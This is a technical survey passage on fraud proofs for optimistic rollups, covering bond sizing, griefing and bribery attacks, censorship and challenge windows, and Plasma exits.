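Nehab and colleagues object most strongly to designs in which the honest side's costs grow in proportion to the attacker's. They calculate that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest side's funds could exhaust it under BoLD's settings. The contract would then accept a false claim, and the attacker could take everything in the rollup. In Dave, the same attacker could only cause a delay. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* compares the designs for an attacker who sacrifices a million ether:

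| Design | Bond (ether) | Honest side's expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.08 | 1,000,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD | 3,600 | 150,000 | 1 week |
| Cartesi's first tournament, single level | 1 | 1 | 20 weeks |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 3 weeks |

The honest side gets its expenses back afterwards, but it has to have the money during the dispute.

The comparison comes from the designers of Dave, and some of its figures favour their design. The expenses listed for Optimism are about twice the 51% in their own paper. A million ether pays for about 333,000 false claims in Dave, which take about five weeks in the standard version. The three weeks in the table match a faster variant that Nehab and colleagues propose for future study but have not proved to work as well. However, the difference in expenses between BoLD and Dave is too large for these adjustments to matter.

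Whether BoLD's costs are dangerous depends on how much money the honest side can raise in time. Anyone can contribute moves, so the honest side can draw on the combined funds of everyone willing to help, and those with deposits in the rollup have a reason to do so. Alvarez and colleagues also say that realistic settings can force an attacker to spend ten times as much as the honest side. This makes an attack expensive but still possible for someone with enough money. Dave better protects a small validator acting alone, but it adds weeks of delay, and its proved time limit is too long to be useful.

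Alvarez and colleagues suggest a compromise between BoLD and a tournament of pairs, in which each match of the tournament is a BoLD dispute among m claims. With 100 false claims and a threshold of one week, BoLD takes at most two weeks, and the honest side's work is proportional to 100. A tournament of pairs takes up to eight weeks, with work proportional to 7. The compromise with m = 11 takes about three weeks over two rounds, with work proportional to 22.

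*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) varies the number of simultaneous disputes during the tournament. In its protocol, which is designed for bridges, competing claims first eliminate each other until one is left. The survivor then faces all the registered challengers in rounds that can double in size. With 100 challengers, rounds of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 disputes leave 37 for a seventh round. The winner of each round uses the losers' bonds to pay for the next, so an honest participant needs only a fixed amount of money to begin. The number of rounds still grows only logarithmically with the number of challengers.

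## Bonds, griefing and collusion

All the dispute designs above require bonds. A bond must be large enough to make false claims unprofitable and to cover the costs of those who disprove them, but small enough for honest participants to raise. A bond that meets one of these conditions may be far too small or too large for another.

### Three conditions on the size of a bond

Let B be the bond, G the proposer's gain from a false claim that goes through, and q the probability that someone disproves the claim in time. With the whole bond as the penalty, cheating is unprofitable under the same condition as in the inspection game:

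qB > (1 − q)G.

Suppose the contract pays a share α of the forfeited bond to the challenger, who spends c on gas and computing. Challenging a false claim pays when

αB > c.

An honest participant with available funds W can post the bond only if

B ≤ W.

Arbitrum One's bridge held about $3.4 billion in October 2024, according to Arbitrum. If a false claim could take all of that money and the chance of detection were 99%, the first condition would require a bond of more than $34 million. At 99.9%, about $3.4 million would be enough. The second condition requires a bond that covers only the gas for one dispute, about $9,000 as calculated below, if the challenger receives the whole bond. A validator with $100,000 could afford that bond, but not one of $3.4 million.

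An attacker may also make a claim that is sure to fail just to cause delay. A dispute can hold up every pending withdrawal from Arbitrum One for another week. Arbitrum assumes that the money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, so delaying $3.4 billion for a week costs users $3.27 million. It therefore recommends a bond of more than $3.7 million. The actual bond is 3,600 ether, or $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used, $2,560 per ether.

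### The griefing ratio of one dispute

The griefing ratio is the defender's loss divided by the attacker's loss. At a ratio of 0.1, an attacker has to lose a dollar to inflict ten cents of damage.

Suppose an attacker posts one false claim on Arbitrum One, contests it down to a single instruction and loses. The honest side has posted 3,600 ether for the correct claim, 555 for the second level of the dispute and 79 for the third, which makes 4,234 ether. At most 2^69 steps can be in dispute, so the search takes up to 69 bisections. Shoup assumes 500,000 gas per bisection and a gas price of 100 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), or 0.05 ether per bisection. If the bonds are locked for two weeks, the honest side's costs are:

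- Gas: 69 × 0.05 = 3.45 ether
- Lost interest at 5% a year: 4,234 × 0.05 × 14/365 = 8.1 ether

The attacker forfeits 4,234 ether and pays similar gas. The griefing ratio is therefore 11.6/4,237, or 0.0027, even if nobody refunds the honest side's gas. Users whose withdrawals are late lose much more than the validators do. They lose $3.27 million, or about 1,280 ether, which raises the ratio to 0.3.

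This ratio counts only final losses. A defender that cannot raise the 4,234 ether in time loses however low the griefing ratio is.

### Bonds on Arbitrum and Optimism

BoLD therefore uses another measure, the resource ratio, which compares what the attacker and the honest side have to spend during the dispute. Arbitrum claims that the attacker has to spend 6.46 times as much as the honest side, assuming a high gas price of 500 gwei.

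Most of this figure follows from the bonds. Each false claim costs the attacker 3,600 ether and can force the honest side to post 555 ether on the level below, where the attacker need not post anything. The ratio of these two bonds is 6.49. But the honest side also needs 3,600 ether for its own claim, so the ratio is lower for small attacks:

| False claims | Attacker's bonds (ether) | Honest side's bonds (ether) | Ratio |
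|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 4,155 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 36,000 | 9,150 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 360,000 | 59,100 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 3,600,000 | 558,600 | 6.4 |

A higher guaranteed ratio requires the bond on each level to be a larger multiple of the one below. With 79 ether on the lowest level, a ratio of ten would mean bonds of 790 and 7,900 ether on the levels above. Arbitrum estimates that a ratio of 1,000 would take a bond of a million ether. Having fewer levels reduces the total bond. An earlier version of BoLD had four levels, with challenge bonds of 1,000, 100 and 10 ether. According to *AIP*, the governance proposal for BoLD, the change to three levels cut the total from 1,110 to 634 ether.

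Optimism's bonds are much smaller:

| | Arbitrum One | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Bond for a claim | 3,600 ether | 0.08 ether |
| Bonds during a dispute | 555 and 79 ether for the two lower levels, none for bisections | One for every move |
| Attacker's spending per ether spent by the honest side | 6.46 ether, according to Arbitrum | At most about 2 ether, according to Nehab and colleagues |

The figures for Optimism come from the designers of Dave, a competing protocol. The figures in the first row differ partly because each claim on Optimism has its own dispute. A false claim need not hold up a correct one, so its bond does not have to cover the cost of delaying every withdrawal. To cause delay, an attacker has to dispute the correct claim and post a bond for each move.

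Few validators have 4,234 ether, worth almost $11 million at the price above. Arbitrum therefore provides a contract that lets people who do not trust each other pool their money to post a claim, and similar pools can pay for the challenge bonds. A thousand people with about 4.2 ether each could cover one dispute, but they would still have to raise the full amount before the deadline. A proposal on Tally, a website where Arbitrum's token holders vote, was to fund one honest proposer with 4,234 ether from their treasury. As the table shows, this would not be enough against ten false claims.

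### Refunds

Once the contract has accepted the correct claim, it can return that claim's bond, but it has not yet determined which bonds on the lower levels supported the claim. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* explains that the lower disputes therefore continue until the honest side has won those too. If each level started with new timers, refunds could take 2TL, where T is the acceptance threshold and L is the number of levels. With a threshold of seven days and three levels, that is 42 days. Arbitrum keeps the timers from the levels above, which reduces the limit to T(L + 1), or 28 days. Honest validators have to keep responding throughout this period, because they may lose their bonds if they stop once the rollup is safe.

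An attacker can also open a lower-level dispute that doesn't affect the correct claim and that no honest validator has reason to join. One of the attacker's claims then wins and gets its bond back. The Arbitrum Foundation accepts this because the attacker can at best break even. If the contract automatically paid winners a reward on top of their bond and gas, an attacker could make money from irrelevant disputes. To prevent this, the contract would have to check that each winning claim had helped to defend the correct one.

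Refunds do not cover the interest lost on a bond. At 5% a year, interest on a bond of 3,600 ether is 180 ether. The Arbitrum Foundation describes a service fee at this rate for proposers who use their own money. Its worked example gives a fee of 0.002 ether an hour, but its formula gives about 0.02, ten times as much.

### Challenging oneself

A proposer can also try to win back its forfeited bond. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) considers a proposer that controls a validator. When an honest validator challenges the proposer's false claim, the proposer has its own validator challenge it as well and deliberately loses to that validator first. If the winner receives a share α of the bond D, the proposer loses only (1 − α)D. With a bond of 100 ether, it loses 50 ether if α is 0.5 and only gas fees if α is 1.

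The false claim still fails, so no money leaves the bridge. But the proposer can try again at little cost until no honest validator is watching. Honest validators pay for checking and gas but receive no reward, which gives them a reason to stop checking.

A proposer without a validator of its own can sell the victory instead. It is the opponent in every dispute over its claim, so it can answer one challenger quickly and keep the others waiting. Lee describes a contract in which validators bid for first place. The proposer deposits an amount equal to the reward, which goes to the highest bidder if the proposer breaks its promise. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If n validators value the reward at amounts spread evenly over a range of width μ, the proposer's expected loss is

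(1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1).

If the whole bond of 100 ether goes to the winner and nine bidders value it at between 99 and 100 ether, the proposer recovers all but 0.2 ether on average. More bidders reduce this loss further, although the paper says earlier that the auction raises the proposer's cost.

Lee's condition for joining the auction is μ > c(n + 1), where c is the cost of taking part. This ignores the risk of paying c and losing. A validator that wins with probability 1/n should require μ > cn(n + 1), so the auction will attract fewer bidders than Lee expects. Having fewer bidders hardly protects the rollup, because the proposer still loses only 0.67 ether when there are two.

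Lee suggests holding the reward in escrow until all disputes over the claim have ended, then awarding it by a fixed rule such as who challenged first. The proposer would then gain nothing by losing early to its own validator. Another suggestion is to have validators post hashes of their decisions before revealing them, so that nobody can copy a challenge. Even with both measures, a proposer can prepare its own challenge in advance, because it knows the claim is false before anyone else does.

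Burning part of the bond, or sending it to a fund that the proposer does not control, penalizes a losing proposer even if its own challenger wins. If the contract burns half, the proposer loses at least half. Arbitrum goes much further, as *AIP* adds a "defender's bounty" of only 1% of the confiscated bonds. The bounty on 4,234 ether is 42 ether, more than the 11.6 ether that the dispute above cost the honest side. A small share of a large bond can therefore repay challengers, while an attacker that challenges itself still loses 99%. The disadvantage is that honest participants need a large bond too.

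### Bribing the watchers

Burning makes another attack cheaper. A proposer about to steal the contents of a bridge can offer the validators part of the money to keep quiet, and a smart contract can pay the bribes automatically. Apel, Avarikioti and colleagues (2025), in *Calyx*, calculate how large the bond must be to prevent this. If a challenger receives the whole bond B and pays c for the fraud proof, it will refuse any bribe below B − c. The attacker has to bribe all n validators but cannot pay out more than the total value V in the rollup. Bribery therefore fails if

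B − c > V/n.

With $1 billion in the rollup, the bond must exceed $100 million if there are ten validators and $1 billion if there is only one. Only independent validators count, because an attacker who runs nine of the ten has only one to bribe.

The condition assumes that the challenger gets the whole bond. If it gets only a share α, the left-hand side becomes αB − c, so burning half the bond roughly doubles the bond required. In the example above, Arbitrum's 1% bounty is worth about $108,000. A lone validator interested only in money would accept a larger bribe, which the attacker could easily fund from a bridge holding $3.4 billion.

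Arbitrum must therefore rely on other protections against bribery. Anyone can challenge a claim, so an attacker does not know whom to bribe, and people with deposits in the rollup would lose their own money if they didn't challenge a false claim. Relying on these protections is reasonable for a large rollup with many independent validators. A small rollup with one known watcher is not protected against bribery unless its bond exceeds the value of everything the rollup holds.

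### Servers that agree on a wrong answer

In the original client–server setting, two servers can skip the work by agreeing on a made-up answer. The referee sees no disagreement and pays both. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that one server is honest and instead assumes that both want only to maximise their profit. Its Minimal Refereed Mechanism makes it profitable for each server to betray the other.

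1. Each server privately sends the client its answer, the running time and a Merkle root over the whole computation.
2. If the two reports match, each server receives d₁, which covers the cost of the computation plus a profit b.
3. If they differ, the client finds the first difference and checks it, much as in the protocol of Canetti and colleagues. A server that passes the check receives a larger payment d₂, and one that fails receives nothing.

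Kong and colleagues set d₂ to twice the greatest cost of the computation and the dispute, plus 2b. If the computation costs $10, a dispute costs an honest server $1, and b is $2, then d₁ is $12 and d₂ is $26. The servers' profits are as follows, with A's first:

| | B computes | B sends the invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | $2, $2 | $15, $0 |
| A sends the invented answer | $0, $15 | $12, $12 |

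A and B would both earn more by colluding than by being honest. But if B sends the invented answer, A can raise its profit from $12 to $15 by doing the computation. B has the same incentive, so the agreement collapses. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' incentive to betray each other benefits the client.

Without the Merkle root, a server could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question and be right half the time without doing any work. Kong and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium both servers report honestly, so the client only has to compare two reports. But honesty is not the best response to every strategy. If server B stops the program early and reports the unfinished result, server A can win by computing only one step further.

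The proof assumes that the servers can talk to each other but cannot make binding agreements. If they sign a contract that fines a traitor $4, betrayal yields $11 instead of $15, and colluding for $12 is again the better choice. The client could raise d₂, but the servers could raise the fine too. Smart contracts make such agreements easy to enforce. The mechanism also fails if one person owns both servers, because that person can collect $24 for no work.

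Smart contracts can also be used against collusion. Kong and colleagues credit Changyu Dong and others with a 2017 scheme that uses them to reward betrayal. The client in that scheme must occasionally run the whole program itself. The Minimal Refereed Mechanism needs only a short check, but each server must do extra work to build the Merkle tree.

### What a reward rule can guarantee

In *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) ask whether a reward rule can ensure both that no honest challenger loses money on average when a proposer posts a false claim, and that the proposer and its accomplices lose at least a fraction η of the proposer's bond D.

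Their model has N challengers, of whom A, fewer than half, collude with the proposer. Each pays an initial cost to find the error and a further cost to carry the dispute through. The contract pays a share α of the bond to the winner or winners and burns the rest. If only one challenger can win, the result depends on who decides the order of the challenges:

- *The proposer sells first place.* An accomplice can outbid everyone, because its payment goes back to the proposer. Honest challengers never win and always lose their initial cost, whatever the size of the bond.
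- *An outside block builder sells first place.* Competition pushes the price up until the winner has almost no profit left to cover its initial cost. This depends on close competition. A challenger with much lower costs than its rivals could still make a profit, so the result rules out a guarantee but does not show that everyone must lose.
- *The order is random.* Each challenger wins with probability 1/N, so the reward must be at least N times the initial cost, plus the cost of one dispute. With 100 challengers, an initial cost of $10 and a dispute cost of $9,000, this is $10,000. The goals conflict only when N is very large relative to the bond.

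The results are better if every valid challenger receives an equal share. First place is then worth nothing, so the order does not matter. If each challenger's total cost is at most c, honest challengers break even when α is at least Nc/D. The coalition recovers a share A/N of the reward, so its loss is large enough when α is at most (1 − η)N/A. Both conditions can hold if

D ≥ cA/(1 − η),

provided that the resulting α is no greater than 1. Take 40 colluders, costs of $1,000 each, and a requirement that the coalition lose 80% of the bond. The formula gives a bond of $200,000:

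| Challengers | Colluding share | Lowest α that covers costs | Highest α that deters fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 160 | 25% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 13% | 1.5 | 1 |

With up to 200 challengers, the bond doesn't have to increase as more honest ones join. Above 200, it has to grow with the number of challengers, and 300 challengers need a bond of $300,000.

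The positive result depends heavily on the limit on colluders. A proposer can create more challengers by opening accounts. If it adds 100 accounts to the first case in the table, each honest challenger receives $500 for $1,000 of work, and the coalition loses only 65% of its bond. The proposer must pay a deposit and dispute costs for each account, but it doesn't have to search for an error it made on purpose. Truebit's rule, which cuts each challenger's payment as others join, removes the gain from extra accounts, but it also reduces what honest challengers earn.

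The contract must also have room for every valid challenge within the window. Lee and colleagues point out that BoLD and Dave deliberately prevent duplicate challenges, so rewarding every challenger would give up some of those designs' savings. Their model has only one stage, while actual disputes have many.

Finally, the first goal is stricter than a rollup needs to reject a false claim, since one willing challenger is enough. Lee and colleagues defend it by arguing that users of an open system should not have to rely on someone who is prepared to lose money. The negative results matter less where such people exist. An exchange with a million dollars in the rollup would spend $9,000 on a dispute even if it had no chance of winning the reward.

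## Challenge windows, censorship and time limits

A fraud proof that arrives after the challenge window closes has no effect. Ethereum does not reverse the attacker's withdrawal, because the contract executed as written. The one-honest-server assumption must therefore include the condition that the honest server's messages arrive in time.

Lee explicitly requires the network to deliver every honest message within some finite time, which might be unknown in advance, and the base chain to resist censorship. A contract, however, must set a specific length for the challenge window. If the window is seven days and a message takes eight, an honest validator loses even though its fraud proof is correct.

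People have already lost money on Ethereum because their transactions came too late. On 12 March 2020, the price of ether fell by more than half within 24 hours, and the rush to sell pushed fees to over ten times their previous level. MakerDAO, a lending system, was auctioning borrowers' collateral at the time. According to *Sliding Window Challenge Process for Congestion Detection* (Lotem, Azouvi and colleagues, 2022), many bidders could not get their bids onto the chain, so others bought the collateral for almost nothing. One user allegedly gained $8.3 million.

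### Why seven days

A seven-day challenge window contains 50,400 Ethereum slots, the 12-second intervals in which one block producer at a time may add a block, and a dispute needs far fewer. The window is this long mainly because Ethereum itself could be attacked. In *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, L2BEAT, a group that rates the security of rollups, calls it a misconception that the number of moves in a dispute determines the window.

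Ethereum picks its block producers at random from those who have locked up ether as stake. In soft censorship, a producer leaves a transaction out of its own block, but a later producer may include it. In strong censorship, producers with more than half of the stake also reject other producers' blocks that contain the transaction, so those blocks drop out of the chain. This can continue for as long as the group keeps its majority. Attackers can use strong censorship to empty an optimistic rollup by posting a false claim and blocking every fraud proof until the challenge window closes. They cannot take ether from an ordinary account this way, because that requires the owner's signature.

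The remedy is for the people who run Ethereum's nodes to switch to new rules that destroy the attackers' stake, a change called a hard fork. L2BEAT divides the week as follows:

- *Day 1.* The community detects the censorship.
- *Days 2 to 6.* Developers and node operators agree on a hard fork, write it and activate it.
- *Day 7.* The honest validators make all their moves in the dispute.

These are estimates, and L2BEAT knows of no precise earlier discussion of how the community would respond. One commenter objected that the fork after the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, took nearly a month. The plan also fails if the attackers can repeat the attack. Attackers with 76% of the stake could lose 51 percentage points in the fork and still hold a majority, 25 of the remaining 49. L2BEAT suggests letting contracts look up the date of the latest hard fork and extend the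 clocks, but this would require a change to Ethereum.

Arbitrum One's window is shorter, at 6.4 days, by accident. Its contract counts Ethereum blocks, and according to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, the developers assumed 13 seconds per block. Blocks now take 12 seconds, so the window ends sooner. Arbitrum still tells operators of other chains that 30,000 blocks take about 4.5 days, which is right for 13-second blocks, but they now take about 4.2. An advantage of counting blocks is that the window pauses if Ethereum stops producing them, whereas a window measured in seconds would keep running.

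### One clock for each player

If a contract set a single deadline for the whole dispute, an attacker could stay silent until there was no time left to answer. A fresh deadline for each move prevents this, but each deadline has to be long enough to outlast censorship. With 70 moves and seven days for each, a dispute could last 490 days.

With the chess clocks described earlier, each player has seven days in total for its moves, so the dispute ends within 14 days, however many moves it takes. Each player can still withstand almost a week of censorship in total, whether continuous or spread out.

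Suppose the honest player has to make 35 of the 70 moves, as in L2BEAT's example, and its clock starts at 168 hours. A commenter on L2BEAT's post reports that on Optimism one move takes up to three hours to compute and the others less than five minutes each, so computing all 35 takes up to six hours. If the attacker keeps each of these moves off Ethereum for four hours, the delays use another 140 hours, and the honest player finishes with 22 hours left. If each delay lasts 4.7 hours, the total is 170.5 hours and the honest player runs out of time.

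The attacker can also wait 4.7 hours before each of its 35 moves, which uses 164.5 hours of its clock. The censorship then comes in short bursts separated by equally long pauses, over about two weeks. L2BEAT's timeline works only if the community detects this pattern, too, within a day.

Fewer moves make such an attack harder to hide. Another commenter proposes that each move carry 4,095 intermediate hashes in a blob, so that each player needs only four moves. The attacker would then have to block each move for about 42 hours.

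L2BEAT also considers soft censorship by 99% of block producers. A transaction then waits 100 blocks, or 20 minutes, on average, but needs about 916 blocks, or three hours, to have a 99.99% chance of inclusion. Separate deadlines would have to allow three hours for each of 35 moves, or about 4.5 days in total, though that much time would be needed only if every move were extremely unlucky. With a shared clock, time left over from quick moves can be used for slow ones, and there is a 99.99% chance that the waits for all 35 moves add up to less than a day.

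### Bidding for block space

Block producers who leave out a transaction lose its fee, so an attacker has to pay them to censor it. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between a defender with budget D and an attacker with budget A. The defender has to get N transactions into T blocks, with at most one in each block. For each block, the defender offers the producer a tip. The attacker sees the offer and can match or exceed it to keep the transaction out. Whoever wins the block pays their own bid.

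The attacker can force a win exactly when

A ≥ D(T − N + 1)/N.

Suppose a defender with $100 needs to get two transactions included within ten blocks and offers a $50 tip in every block. The attacker can let one transaction through but has to match the tip in the other nine blocks, which costs $450. With $450, the attacker can win by matching every tip up to $50 and letting higher ones through, because the defender cannot afford two tips above $50.

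For a BoLD dispute, Berger and colleagues take T = 50,000 and N = 60, so the attacker needs about 832 times the defender's budget. They assume the attacker could steal $10 billion and would spend up to that amount, so the defender needs $12 million, or $200,000 per move. With the earlier figure of $3.4 billion for Arbitrum's bridge, the defender would need about $4.1 million.

A common way to estimate the cost of censorship is to multiply the cost per block by the number of blocks. This is accurate if the cost per block is the highest tip the defender can afford for all its moves. If that tip is $200,000, the estimate for 50,000 blocks is $10 billion, and the exact result is $9.99 billion. An ordinary tip of, say, $10 gives only $504,000 for a week of censorship, which is far too low because the defender can raise the tip. Using the defender's whole budget of $12 million as the tip gives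 $600 billion for 50,000 blocks, which is 60 times too high.

The defender needs a smaller budget if some block producers cost more to bribe. About 2% of producers use Ethereum's default software, which fills each block with the transactions that offer the highest tip per unit of gas. To keep out a move that uses 0.5 million gas, the attacker has to fill the other 29.5 million in the block at the same tip per unit or higher, which costs at least 59 times the defender's tip. These blocks account for more than half of the attacker's total cost and reduce the budget the defender needs to $5.6 million.

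Under FOCIL, a proposed change to Ethereum, each member of a committee could list transactions for the next block to include, so the attacker would have to bribe every member. With 20 members, the defender would need only about $600,000. But L2BEAT's *Cont*, a discussion of shorter windows, points out that the attacker might instead pay the block producer not to produce a block. The defender's position would then be closer to the first version of the game.

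The $12 million comes on top of almost $11 million in bonds, and the contract does not refund tips. The defender may also need more than 60 moves, because the attacker can open further disputes. Under the formula, 600 moves would require $121 million. The game leaves out Ethereum's base fee, the part of the fee that rises when blocks are full. Berger and colleagues expect the base fee to make filling many blocks in a row unsustainable, but do not rule out that an attacker could exploit it. The model therefore supports using a long window to guard against bribery, but its dollar figures are rough.

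### Censorship and flooding on the rollup

Disputes take place on Ethereum, so a rollup's sequencer cannot block a fraud proof, but it can ignore users' transactions, including withdrawal requests. Rollups therefore let users submit transactions through a contract on Ethereum, a mechanism called forced inclusion. After a fixed delay, the rollup's rules require validators to execute such a transaction even if the sequencer left it out. Any claim that omits the transaction is then false, and any validator can disprove it.

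If the delay is 24 hours and the sequencer ignores a withdrawal request, the user can force the request through a day later and then wait the usual week. The user has to pay Ethereum's fees, which may be too high for a small account. Forced inclusion protects users' ability to leave the rollup, but it is too slow for normal uses such as a trade that depends on the current price.

An outsider can have much the same effect as a censoring sequencer by flooding the rollup with transactions. Chaliasos and colleagues studied transactions that contain random data but do almost no computation. Random data hardly compresses, so it quickly fills the data space in a batch. The transactions are cheap because they use little gas on the rollup, and the rollup's data price follows Ethereum's blob price instead of the rollup's own congestion. In May 2025, crowding out other users on Optimism this way would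 have cost about 0.87 ether an hour, although users could get through by offering higher tips.

The same method can force a rollup to create batches faster than it can post them. Chaliasos and colleagues calculated that spending 10 ether this way would cause a delay of 579 Ethereum blocks (1.9 hours) on Arbitrum and 1,086 blocks (3.6 hours) on Base. Spending the same amount to fill Ethereum's blob space directly would cause a delay of 398 blocks. Such an attack delays when a batch and the claim about it are posted, but does not shorten the time for disputing the claim. All the affected teams have since adopted at least one countermeasure.

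Computation can be mispriced as well. Chaliasos and colleagues created transactions that used little gas but took a lot of computation to prove, which delayed a validity-proof rollup by more than eight hours, about 94 times the normal delay. An optimistic rollup would face a more serious problem if a low-gas transaction made a block very slow to emulate. If an attacker could make the three-hour computation on Optimism 56 times slower, it would use up an honest validator's entire seven-day clock. The experiments did not test this attack on optimistic rollups.

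### The cost of waiting

While a withdrawal is pending, its owner cannot use the money. At 5% interest a year, a week's wait for the 3 ether in the earlier withdrawal example costs about 0.003 ether. The delay is more of an inconvenience than the lost interest, which is why users pay liquidity providers for fast withdrawals.

The provider has to wait instead. If it pays out $10 million a day and each withdrawal takes seven days, it has $70 million tied up at any time. Interest on that sum is about $9,600 a day, or 0.1% of what it pays out that day. With a one-day window, it would need only $10 million and could charge much less.

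Besides the cost of interest, the provider can lose fees by running out of money. If users withdraw $70 million on one day, it has none left for a week and loses the fees it could have earned. It therefore has to charge more when many people want to leave at once, or turn some of them away. It also cannot replace a unique item, such as a digital artwork, because it does not own a second copy on Ethereum.

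Fast withdrawals have also served as an argument for longer windows. In *Nearly-zero cost attack scenario on Optimistic Rollup*, an early online discussion, one participant who had used a two-week window in a prototype suggested that months or even a year might be acceptable, because most users would leave immediately through atomic swaps, exchanges in which either both sides pay or neither does. But swap providers need more capital when the window is longer, so users would pay for the extra security through higher fees.

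### Shorter and adaptive windows

L2BEAT has reduced its minimum challenge window from seven days to five for Stage 1 rollups, in which a security council can still change the contracts immediately. It argues that users of these rollups already accept a more likely risk than a majority attack on Ethereum. The five days include one day to overcome bribery and four for network failures, which is eight times the 12 hours that L2BEAT treats as the worst past failure. The minimum is still seven days for Stage 2 rollups, which must withstand a majority attack.

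Whether one day is enough to allow for bribery depends on how many transactions the defender needs. L2BEAT calculates that a tip of about $14 million would get one transaction through within a day against an attacker with $100 billion. If the defender needed 60 transactions in that day, they would need $840 million under Berger and colleagues' formula.

In its earlier discussion, L2BEAT assumed that a single challenge would extend the window to seven days. The initial window then only has to be long enough for one transaction. Against an attacker with $10 billion, the defender needs:

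| Initial window | Blocks | Defender's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | $33 million |
| 24 hours | 7,200 | $1.39 million |
| 7 days | 50,400 | $200,000 |

Undisputed withdrawals would be faster, while a disputed claim would still get the full week. A commenter replied that attackers can combine methods, and might overload a validator's connection, push any transaction that gets through out of the queue, and bribe block producers in the meantime. If network attacks take up 23 hours of a one-day window, only one hour is left for bidding, and the defender needs $33 million instead of $1.39 million.

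To guard against strong censorship as well, *Reducing challenge times in rollups* (Felten, 2023) proposes that a contract check for signs of it. When a majority rejects a block, its slot stays empty, and the contract can count empty slots by comparing the number of blocks with the time that has passed. If at least 10% of producers do not censor, they should produce about 69 blocks in 688 slots (about 2 hours and 18 minutes), and the chance that they produce 34 or fewer is below one in a million. So if no more than 34 slots are empty, at least one of their blocks has almost certainly stayed on the chain, and it could have included a fraud proof. The rollup can then accept an undisputed claim early. Otherwise it waits the full seven days.

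About 1% of slots are normally empty, or seven out of 688, so the test would usually pass. According to a commenter, more than 10% were empty in the first 24 hours after an Ethereum upgrade in 2023. The test would probably have failed then, delaying withdrawals but putting no money at risk. Two other problems are more serious. Ethereum announces block producers in advance, so an attacker can wait until it controls a long run of slots. Repeating a failed test also increases the chance of passing it by luck. Longer and stricter tests reduce both problems, but L2BEAT reports that the proposal was abandoned in 2024 because of possible attacks.

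Lotem and colleagues propose a window that stays open while Ethereum is congested, up to a maximum length. The contract lets the window close once at least K blocks in a run of N consecutive blocks are uncongested. Simpler rules would be easier to manipulate. If the contract counted uncongested blocks over an unlimited period, an attacker who produced even a few blocks could eventually supply enough to close the window. If it required an unbroken run of uncongested blocks, the attacker could interrupt it by filling one block with transactions to itself.

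They calculated that a three-hour deadline would resist more than 99% of attacks by miners with up to a third of the computing power. These figures date from before Ethereum replaced mining with staking. The method is useful against general congestion like that of March 2020, but it would not detect targeted bribery, because block producers can leave out a single fraud proof while fees stay low and their blocks look normal.

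## Data availability, Plasma exits and the move to rollups

An honest validator that makes every move in time still loses a dispute if it does not have the transaction batch. Suppose a proposer posts a new state commitment and the hash of a batch of 500 transactions but withholds the batch. A validator cannot execute the transactions, so it cannot compute the right state or tell whether the proposer's state is wrong. It also cannot win a dispute, because bisection requires it to supply its own state commitments from the middle of the run, and the one-step proof for reading a transaction must contain that transaction's data.

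Feist (2019) points out in *Primer on data availability checks* that a proposer can conceal a fraudulent transaction by withholding just a hundred bytes of a 10-megabyte block.

A validity proof would rule out a false state, but withholding data would still harm users. Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin (2018), in *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs*, explain that users need the current state to make Merkle proofs about their accounts. If nobody has the data behind the latest state commitment, some accounts may become permanently inaccessible.

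### Why a contract cannot punish withholding

A validator could report that the batch is missing, but it has no way to prove this. Suppose it raises the alarm at noon, and at five past twelve the batch is there for anyone to download. The producer may have withheld the batch until the alarm, or the validator may have lied. The network may also have lost the data for a few minutes. Someone who looks at 12:05 sees the same thing in all three cases, so every simple rule for a contract goes wrong in one of them:

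- If the contract fines the producer, a false alarm costs an honest producer money.
- If it fines the validator, a dishonest producer can withhold a batch, wait for an honest validator to complain, and then publish it.
- If it fines nobody, anyone can raise false alarms for free and make everyone else check them. Feist warns that this allows denial-of-service attacks.

The contract could instead order the producer to post the missing data on Ethereum. In *Plasma*, Poon and Buterin (2017) rejected this for large blocks because posting them is expensive and it is unclear who should pay.

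### One user's exit from a Plasma chain

Plasma lets users withdraw their money when they cannot get the data, so nobody has to determine who is to blame. An operator runs a separate chain and posts only the Merkle root of each block on Ethereum. The root is 32 bytes regardless of how many transactions the block contains. The operator is supposed to publish the full block elsewhere, for example on a website.

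Buterin's *Minimal Viable Plasma* (2018) is a simplified specification for payments. It represents money as outputs, as Bitcoin does. Each output is an amount with an owner, and a payment uses up whole outputs and creates new ones. A user called Alice might go through the following steps:

1. *Deposit.* Alice sends 10 ether to the Plasma contract on Ethereum. The contract creates block 100, which contains a single output of 10 ether for her.
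2. *Transfer.* Alice pays Bob 4 ether. Her transaction uses up the 10-ether output and creates one of 4 ether for Bob and one of 6 ether for herself. The operator includes it in block 120 and posts the block's root.
3. *Confirmation.* Alice downloads block 120, checks it, and sends Bob a second signature to confirm the payment.
4. *Exit claim.* To withdraw her 6 ether, Alice sends the contract the output's position, the transaction that created it, a Merkle proof that block 120 contains this transaction, and the confirmation signature.
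5. *Challenge.* Anyone can cancel the exit by showing that Alice has already spent the 6 ether. This takes the later transaction, a Merkle proof that a block contains it, and her confirmation of it.
6. *Payment.* After 14 days, the contract pays the unchallenged claims in order of age, starting with the oldest outputs.

In Poon and Buterin's version, Alice also posts a bond with her claim and loses it if a challenge succeeds.

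The contract does not check where Alice's money came from, so the operator can invent money. Suppose the contract holds 1,000 ether for its users. In block 150, the operator creates an output of 1,000 ether for itself out of nothing, withholds the block and claims an exit. Nobody can challenge the claim, because the operator has not spent the output. But the users' outputs are all older than block 150, so if the users claim in time, the contract pays them their 1,000 ether first and has nothing left for the operator.

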